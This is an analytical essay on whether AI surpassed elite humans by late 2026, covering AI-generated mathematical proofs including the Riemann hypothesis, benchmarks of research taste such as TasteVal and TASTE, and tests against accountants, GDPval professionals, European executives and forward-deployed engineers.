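On 6 October, a month after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Lean proofs accompanied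 42% of the 372, but four days after the release, when the paper came out, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original conjectures. Besides the three withdrawn manuscripts, fourteen needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI could not have used 10,000 agents per problem at that price, so these results depended much less on massive search than the Navier–Stokes proof did.

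Specialists were impressed by the ideas as well as the number of results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called the model's solutions to two problems "deeply creative". Both used a favourite trick of Sauer's, replacing a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, though the problems "could not be farther apart". The release also contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Tim Santens had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction".

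### The Riemann hypothesis

The full conjecture fell about six weeks later. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s at which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of it, the hypothesis implies that for all x above 2,657

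|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis gives a weaker guarantee of the same kind.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Buckmaster on fluid equations, released a proof found with internal versions of Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. A version posted on 25 November had 76,000 lines. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describes primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7.

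Alpöge is an expert in number theory, so the proof is evidence of what such an expert can do with AI. It doesn't show whether Claude would have found the route alone. The October release is better evidence of what AI can do alone, even though most of its problems are less famous, because people usually gave the model only the question and the published literature.

### A third of the best-known problems

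A few spectacular proofs could give a misleading picture if companies publicise only their successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead starts from a list of open problems, ranked by how often research papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance, and the count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Neither point comes close to explaining such a large increase.

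The count is also evidence against the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single exceptions that refute a general claim. A fast machine can search for these without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. The rest were mostly general proofs, for which a list of examples is no help.

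AI has therefore passed the elite at proving theorems, in the sense relevant to the forecasts. The leading specialists had tried and failed for decades to solve many of these problems.

### Why mathematics went first

Terence Tao says this happened in mathematics before other sciences because results can be checked, the work is digital, and there is plenty of data.

Checking proofs matters after training too, because it lets a company publish a proof that nobody on its staff understands. Tao (2026) notes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or care. Other sciences have no such test. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI could do what Johannes Kepler did with the planets, testing one odd relationship after another for twenty years, if it had data as good as Tycho Brahe's. Tao replied that having ideas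 is only one of many steps in science, and that confirming one can take decades or longer.

Because the work is digital, an AI never has to wait for a laboratory or a patient, and a failed approach costs little.

The training data in mathematics are good as well as plentiful, because few professions have written down what they know so completely or with so few errors. Mathematicians have spent centuries restating results in their most natural form, replacing clumsy first proofs with better ones, and organizing the results into textbooks. Tao points out that AI systems learn from the product of that work.

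Most jobs meet only one or two of these conditions. A law firm's work is largely digital, but it may take years for a court to show whether a contract was well drafted, and the most instructive files are confidential. The explanation is therefore a reason to be cautious about extending the mathematical results to such work, but it does not show that AI will stay behind the best people there.

### The problems that remain

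Tao has also stressed that most problems at the frontier stay unsolved even with heavy computation. OpenAI's October figures are consistent with that, since the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. But those attempts used few resources, and nobody knows how many more would have succeeded with as many as went into Navier–Stokes. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in December. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes AI companies as particularly keen to settle it.

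The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a good example of a limit, because it meets Tao's first two conditions and progress has still been modest. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as

y² = x³ − 2

Mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is also a solution. Drawing more lines through known solutions gives infinitely many others, and on this curve they all come from the first one, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 5 needs five independent starting solutions.

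Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record didn't reach 29 until 2024. AI-assisted searches then raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. These searches used the technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. In outline, mathematicians take a family of curves that all have many independent solutions and search it for a curve with a few more.

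A computer can easily check a record by testing whether the 32 given solutions are independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes the problem in a collection of open problems whose answers a program can verify. Finding the curve is the hard part, and suitable candidates become much rarer with each increase in rank. AI has taken a human method further than people had, but it has not yet found a better method or settled whether ranks have a limit.

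This is a limit on AI, but it does not support the forecast that the elite will stay ahead, because no human has found a curve of higher rank without AI. That forecast requires a class of theorems that leading mathematicians can prove and AI cannot. In October, First Proof looked for such theorems in ten fields, and some AI system proved every one. Still, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could remain uneven for a long time. A few specialists may well still lead in some areas of mathematics.

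### What mathematicians say is left to people

Many mathematicians answer that proving theorems was never the main point of their work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) calls it a mistake to think otherwise, and describes proof as the way mathematicians validate discoveries. Mathematicians who take this view usually name choosing problems, building theories, and understanding the results as the human parts of the work. Each claim could mean that AI cannot do the work well, or that people should do it whether or not AI can. Only the first meaning counts as evidence that AI will stay below the best mathematicians.

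The argument that people will still be needed to choose problems is mostly about their role, not their ability. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that mathematicians will still be needed to formulate and rank questions, but they concede that AI may become better at this too. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, says outright that the issue is not who is more able, even at proposing good questions. Braverman argues that AI can help explore the options but cannot decide what matters to people, who are "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased". That may be right, but it would still be right if AI had far better taste in problems than we do.

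There is little direct evidence about AI's ability to find good conjectures and definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this ability at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to test AI on it.

Building theories is a better candidate for an ability that AI lacks. A theory changes which questions people can ask, and its value may appear only decades later. *Will AI kill us all* gives the example of Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois, who both worked on why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. None of the 2026 results is clearly a framework like Galois's, but they contain more than new uses of old tools. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely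 fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

Peter Sarnak has proposed a direct test, which *From Solvers to Research* describes. An AI would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. The conjecture bounds a sequence of whole numbers, τ(n), which come from multiplying out a simple infinite product. For every prime p,

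|τ(p)| ≤ 2p^(11/2)

For p = 2, for instance, τ is −24 and the bound is about 90.5. The statement is short, but Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied on a vast theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built in the years before. An AI that succeeded would have had to invent a substitute for that theory. Failure would be weaker evidence, because no person has proved the conjecture under those conditions either.

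Tao divides the life of a result into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, winning the community's acceptance, and working it into the definitive theory of the field. AI is very strong at the first two but currently weak at explaining. Tao complains that AI-written proofs dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new idea, and First Proof's October referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. But Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably, and ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, already had adequate citations in seven.

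Acceptance is human by definition, since it consists of other mathematicians absorbing a result and using it. The last stage, which Tao considers the most valuable and the least open to AI, is harder to classify. It involves finding the right general statement and proof, a skill an AI might acquire, but also agreeing on what to teach the next generation, which is a community's decision. The two have always gone together, so it is hard to tell how much of Tao's confidence depends on each.

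Aaronson argues that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, which is a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource the task" to AI as well. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) starts from a commitment to human flourishing and derives the need for human leadership from that. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". None of these positions requires people to be better than AI at any part of mathematics, so they would not be refuted if AI learned to build theories as well as it now proves theorems.

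## Choosing questions and designing research

Mathematicians have hardly any measurements of AI's taste in problems, but researchers in other fields have begun to collect some. Many academics expect people's taste in problems to keep them in charge of science. The essay *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* lists taste in choosing questions among the things "not currently amenable to automation" and argues that it becomes more valuable as competent execution becomes easy to obtain.

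Both people and AI can be good at one part of research taste and poor at another. By late 2026 the leading models designed studies at least as well as strong researchers, but they were more careless in interpreting results and mostly chose worse questions than an elite researcher.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight machine learning research problems. The paper keeps the problems secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but it describes a similar one that was not used. In that problem, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to choose 500 million to train a small language model on. Each language counts equally towards the score, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how much junk to filter out and how often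 to repeat the Zulu text.

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two roles to separate taste from programming skill. The person or model under test describes experiments and reads the reports. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a human. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

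The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same budget as the models and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

They measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. Suppose the best expert finishes with a score of 80 after 40 hours of computing, and a model first reaches 80 after 20 hours. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, because it needed half the computing. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

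| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% range | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
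| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

In the last column, 0 is the score of a crude starting solution and 1 is the best expert's final score. The ranges for the multiplier are wide because there were only eight problems and results differed enormously between them. Of the four models ahead of the experts, only Opus 5.5 has a range entirely above 1.

Until December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (range 1.7 to 5.0), a rate that would increase it sixteenfold in a year. Final results have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. Most of Opus 5.5's advantage over the expert was in efficiency. It typically needed less than half the expert's computing to do equally well, but its final improvement on the starting solution was only 14% larger than the expert's.

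The human baseline is strong, but probably not elite. Experts made 24 attempts at eight problems, so the best human attempt at each was on average the best of three, or about the 75th percentile if the specialists were drawn at random. The comparison also favours the humans in some ways, because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human one. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's cost $9,123, so a laboratory could run about thirty model attempts for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best.

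All eight problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom has. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four of the problems that hid the scoring rule and the practice examples. On these versions, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the harder versions and might also have done worse on them.

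Others have also found that AI does well when the goal is clear. Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. They want to hand such well-specified problems to AI so that people have more time for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". That division of work is reasonable today, but their experiment did not test whether AI is bad at those bets.

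### Reading the results

The TasteVal experts were better than the models at judging whether a result meant anything. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. If repeating the same experiment moves the score by half a point, a single gain of 0.3 points is no reason to adopt a new method. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to stick with an idea once it had started, and to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

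These observations come from reading a selection of transcripts, so they are less reliable than the scores. The habit also did little harm here, because Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen problems whose scores contain little noise. It would do more harm in nutrition or psychology, where chance can easily produce a result that looks important.

More thinking seems to help. When software made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments, for up to 200,000 tokens at a time, it often wrote down in advance what it expected to see and what would make it stop. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary one, though the uncertainty range included no improvement. If the gain is real, the carelessness comes partly from how people run the models.

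A good researcher can also guess how an experiment will turn out and skip those with an obvious answer. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. They compared the models' error with the error from repeating the last score and with the error that chance makes unavoidable. Models had closed about half the gap between the two, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it around October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier is growing, so it probably explains only part of the models' progress at design.

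### Where new ideas come from

None of the success on TasteVal depended on an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final submissions by how original they were. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined known methods, and a few changed the structure of a known method. Neither these submissions nor about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts contained a component that was missing from the literature. The human experts invented nothing either. They tuned a known recipe in 20% of their submissions, combined known methods in 72% and changed the structure of one in 8%. Sticking to known methods is sensible with 40 hours of computing and a score to beat, so the test is weak evidence about who is more inventive.

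Epoch AI has tried to test directly whether models can invent. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which models try to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

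This is the clearest sign that AI falls short at invention, but the evidence comes from one technique, which Epoch AI picked because it had already worked. Nobody knows how many human teams with the same brief and budget would have matched that technique. Most would presumably have failed, since most research ideas fail.

Another approach is to ask scientists what they think of AI's ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared ideas from AI and from experts, with more than 100 language-processing researchers taking part. AI's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' scored 4.84, with little difference on most other measures.

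Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, put similar questions to scientists about their own work. They used AI to extract the puzzle addressed by each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed their own hypotheses. Nineteen were chat models that answer without first reasoning at length, and seven were reasoning models. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings of hypotheses drawn from their papers. The study appeared in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of that autumn.

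The models rarely hypothesized that an expected effect was absent. The scientists did so in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. A field needs these hypotheses to correct its mistakes. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from the literature, because journals publish far more positive than negative findings.

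The chat models' hypotheses were alike, a familiar complaint about AI's ideas, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors'. The scientists did not rate the human hypotheses alongside AI's, so the study can't show which were better.

Ideas that seem novel in a proposal may also lose that novelty when someone carries out the research. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a study of 900 AI agents in 35 simulated laboratories. The agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. This need not contradict the 2024 result, because readers can find a short proposal original when it combines two familiar things in an unfamiliar way, even if the finished study contains no new concept.

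### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI with James Snyder, a leading expert on American politics who was Hall's adviser and frequent co-author. They gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, as examples of good taste, to 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics.

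AI models and doctoral students in the field graded the proposals. They compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. The students knew little of Snyder's work. For each pair, the graders decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach people more about something important.

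On research design, GPT-4 won 9% of its comparisons with Snyder. Early models tended to propose crude studies, such as comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, even though the two groups differ in many other ways. From January 2026, nearly all new models won more than half. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93%, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did nearly as well, and Anthropic's newest models also beat Snyder, by smaller margins.

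In choosing questions, no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons, and GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some cheaper models. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only one of the 19 models whose questions did significantly better than Snyder's. With so many models tested, a single success could be luck, and the newer Fable 5.2 did not repeat it.

The result on design may overstate AI's ability. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have improved their methods since. A published study also had to work with the data that existed, while a proposal only has to sound feasible. The result on questions may understate AI's ability, because it compares a model's ordinary proposals with the best-known work of a long career. A model could do worse in that comparison and still choose better questions than most political scientists.

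Still, the two skills clearly did not improve together, which matters for the AI Futures Project's early dates. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into that group's forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August. The chance that better taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as at designing experiments, which has not happened, at least in political science.

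A model with mediocre taste could propose a thousand research questions and keep the best one, if it could identify it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researcher felt strongly confident in the comparison and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

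Fable 5 was the best model and agreed with it 60% of the time, on about 55 of 92 pairs, when tossing a coin would get 46. Chance could explain the scores of nearly all the models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at other work. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts. When both answered the same prompt, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal followed the prompt.

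Bao and colleagues found much the same with older models. They asked DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web to rate hypotheses on the scale the scientists had used. The models' ratings never had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated AI's hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. An AI that rates hypotheses this way would be a poor choice for picking one question out of a thousand.

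### What agreement with experts can show

These tests of judgment reward AI for having the same opinions as experts, but an AI with better taste than the experts would also disagree with them. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better. The experts' label is right with probability e, the AI is right with probability j, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

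agreement = e × j + (1 − e) × (1 − j)

If an expert is right on 80% of pairs, an AI that is always right will agree with the expert on only 80% of them, while a second expert who makes exactly the same mistakes will agree on all of them.

TASTE's figures could mean that Fable 5's taste is worse than the researchers' or that it is just as good. If the researchers' mistakes are unrelated to one another, their 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, and Fable 5's score of 60% means that it is right about 64% of the time. But the researchers read the same papers and may share some misconceptions. If each is right only 72% of the time, they could still agree on 77% of pairs because they often make the same mistake. In that case, if Fable 5's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, its score of 60% means that it is also right about 72% of the time.

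For most models the simpler explanation is more likely, because they scored close to 50%, and an AI with real insight would score that low only if the experts' labels were almost worthless. Agreement with experts is therefore a useful test for bad taste. It becomes less useful as AI approaches the experts' level, and cannot show that AI has passed them.

TASTE is reliable because it keeps only the proposals researchers felt sure about, but this also makes it conservative, since it leaves out those that divided or puzzled them. A proposal like Copernicus's, which is Wolf's example, would probably have been left out or confidently given a low score. Working scientists also lean towards safe ideas. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, a hypothesis's chance of being true influenced whether scientists wanted to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did, and they preferred ideas that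 resembled their own. An AI trained to agree with them would learn the same caution.

In Hall and Myers's test, the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. If they had chosen at random, every model would have had a win rate of 50%, so disagreement alone can't explain a model's clear loss, but it would hide much of any real improvement. Hall and Myers wonder whether questions in such a field have any quality apart from people's attachment to work by other people. Their results are weak evidence against this, because the graders did not know which proposals came from a person.

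### Waiting to see which ideas succeed

Researchers can assess an idea by what happened to it later instead of asking for opinions. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used the journal that published it. They reduced each recent article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing. A judge then had to say which of four journal tiers, from exceptional to limited, the article came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

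| Judge, on 120 pitches in management research | Right |
|---|---|
| Small model trained on 4,479 earlier pitches and their outcomes | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading reasoning models, March 2026 | 31.1% |

The experts' figure is less impressive than the result of a usual vote because each pitch received only about three ratings from the 48 experts, and the figure leaves out ties. Gong and colleagues also tried seven other social sciences, but had no human scores for comparison. In those fields, the accuracy of their best trained models ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

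So AI can cheaply learn a kind of taste that the leading models lacked. The larger part of the training across all eight fields took about $80 in fees and 72 hours of computing on one chip. Teaching a model to reason before giving its verdict worked less well than only showing it the outcomes, which suggests that this taste is hard to put into words. Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on their scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than one reviewer's ratings predicted another's.

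But a journal's decision is an expert opinion. It averages out differences between individual reviewers but not the prejudices they share with their field, so the trained model may partly have learned which topics are in fashion. Gong and colleagues call journal tier only a proxy for quality. Citations have a similar problem, because they depend on the journal's prestige and on whom the authors know, and they also take years to accumulate. A better test would give a model only what scientists knew in, say, 2010, ask it which questions to pursue, and check which of those questions led to working treatments or confirmed predictions. That test still couldn't assess questions that nobody had pursued.

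The strongest reason to expect a lasting human lead is that it takes a long time to find out whether a research question was a good one. A TasteVal experiment gives an answer within hours, while the value of a research programme may take ten years to become clear. AI therefore gets far less practice at choosing questions than at designing studies, which fits the uneven progress in political science.

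However, people learn from the same slow feedback. A scientist who starts three projects a year for thirty years sees how 90 turn out, and Gong and colleagues' model learned from nearly fifty times as many. Feedback also speeds up when AI does the research itself. If a study that used to take a year takes a day, a laboratory can try a hundred questions and keep the ones that produce useful results. That could happen soon in machine learning or in studies of existing data, but it will take much longer where a question needs a clinical trial or a new telescope.

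Recent history also makes it risky to treat the present gap as permanent. For nearly two years, the models' designs improved little against Snyder's, and anyone looking at the results in late 2025 could have concluded that AI lacked some skill that is hard to put into words. Within a year, the best model was winning 93% of comparisons. AI's ability to choose questions may improve in the same way a few years later.

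Questions that open a new field are the most likely exception. Wolf counts one or two such shifts a year, so fifty years contain at most about a hundred examples to learn from. But few people have made more than one, and it is hard to tell how much of their success came from taste and how much from luck.

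## Professional and engineering work that is hard to check

As with opening a new field of research, it can take months or years to find out whether an accountant, consultant or engineer did a job well. Some of their work is easy to check because it has right answers, as a set of accounts does, unlike a plan for closing a factory. By late 2026 AI was ahead of ordinary professionals on some well-specified work and seemed to be behind them on open-ended work, but hardly anyone had compared it with the best professionals on either.

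### Twelve accountants

Mercor, which hires professionals to produce tasks and data for AI developers, tested 12 licensed accountants on four month-end closes, the monthly routine of settling a company's books (Barton 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Each accountant had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Working without AI, they averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to around 90%. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts and scored 100% every time. It took less than ten minutes per attempt, while most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. For each requirement met, the AI cost $0.21 and the accountants cost $10.35.

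Mercor calls the accountants junior, although they had about five and a half years' experience on average. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%, so AI would probably have beaten a typical mid-level accountant too. Nobody tested a senior accountant, and because the AI scored 100%, the test could not have shown that a leading accountant was better.

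Mercor took the tasks from a harder benchmark and simplified them. That benchmark was designed to defeat AI models, so its tasks had hidden requirements that built on one another, and overlooking a single number could ruin most of an answer. An accountant who gets each of ten figures right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time, so someone who understands accounting well may still score low because of a few lapses of attention.

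The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never seen these companies' files before. Someone who has closed the same books for three years knows where the unusual items are. Barton accepts that the tasks tested what AI does best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out talking to clients and working out what to ask them. Mercor sells data and expert work, so it has an interest in how people see such benchmarks, though a perfect AI score does little to promote sales of human data.

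### A win over one professional

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers many more kinds of work, with tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work.

1. A professional does the task and hands in the result, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet.
2. An AI model gets the same instructions and files and produces its own version.
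3. Another professional in the same occupation looks at both, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

When GDPval came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of its comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. Both scores are now out of date, since several generations of stronger models have followed.

A professional with 14 years' experience is a good example of strong performance, but an AI that beats one may still be well below the best people in the field. Suppose an AI beats a typical experienced professional 71% of the time, and one of the best people in the field would beat the same professional 95% of the time. By the rating formula used in chess, the AI should then beat the best person only about 11% of the time. If the best person would beat the typical professional only 75% of the time, the AI's chance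 rises to about 45%. GDPval did not measure how far the best lawyers or nurses are above typical ones, so we can't tell from it which estimate is closer to the truth. Both estimates are also slightly too high, because OpenAI's 71% includes ties.

The judges may also fail to recognise work that is better than their own. Human raters limit training in the same way.

In GDPval, as in Mercor's study, the instructions and files contain most of what the worker needs to know, whereas real clients often leave out something essential.

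### Questions for executives

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on advice for European executives. Forty-seven professionals in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote its 413 questions, based on cases they had worked on. Each question describes a situation in about 200 words and states a goal, but gives no steps for reaching it. For example, a good answer about cutting jobs in Germany might have to discuss the works council (the elected body that represents employees) even if the question didn't mention one.

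Whoever wrote a question also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. An answer counted as solving the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for general quality.

| Who answered | Questions solved | General quality (out of 5) | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
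| Human experts (33 questions only) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |

The experts solved far more questions than Fable 5 but scored only slightly higher on general quality. This is probably because they had also written the questions and the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. An equally good expert who was new to the question would almost certainly have met less than 95% of the checklist. The graders also often disagreed about how good an answer was, with a correlation of only 0.29 between two graders' quality marks.

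The way Arnal and colleagues selected the questions also put AI at a disadvantage. They rejected any question on which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met more than 60% of the checklist. Question writers needed about 30 attempts on average to get a question past this filter. The filter favours requirements that AI tends to miss, some of which other experts may miss too.

The best evidence for a real human lead is that graders ranked the human answer first of the seven answers 74% of the time, compared with the 14% expected by chance. The graders also marked the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings, but this is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

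The lead probably belonged to competent professionals, not elite executives. Arnal and colleagues recruited people with direct experience of European business, but based their pay on the going rate for early-career roles, which few leading executives would accept. The study appeared in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the models it tested were much weaker than those available by the end of the year. Each model also received only a single prompt, with no tools or files.

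The models scored lowest on reasoning and generally did better on communication and local knowledge. Arnal and colleagues left a closer study of the mistakes for future work. Each question was meant to be self-contained, so a model could fail by overlooking something an expert would think of, but not by failing to ask the customer for more information.

### The customer who asks for the wrong thing

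*FDE-GYM* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI asks questions. FDE stands for forward-deployed engineer, someone a software vendor sends to work inside a customer's organisation. Industry experts turned real projects into 20 scenarios in 18 sectors, and varied the facts to make 95 tasks.

In one scenario, a vice-president at a drilling company wants an AI success story for the November board meeting and asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, neither of which would save the company money. An old script wrongly attributes some of the lost drilling time to a contractor, who disputes it, and this delays that month's credit. The vice-president has said the script is outside the project. A good engineer would have to notice the problem anyway, find the rule in the contract, confirm it with the cost engineer, and get approval from someone who is away that week.

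The AI agent works in a simulation of the company. It can read documents, change the software and send messages to scripted members of staff. Yang and colleagues then run the system it delivers on new data and see how much the customer's own business figures improve. Unless the agent causes an incident, such as acting without permission, the score is

S = U − C

U is the improvement as a share of what the experts' solution achieves, so 0 means no change and 1 means as good as the experts'. C is a penalty for taking up the staff's time. A task counts as resolved if the score is at least 0.8.

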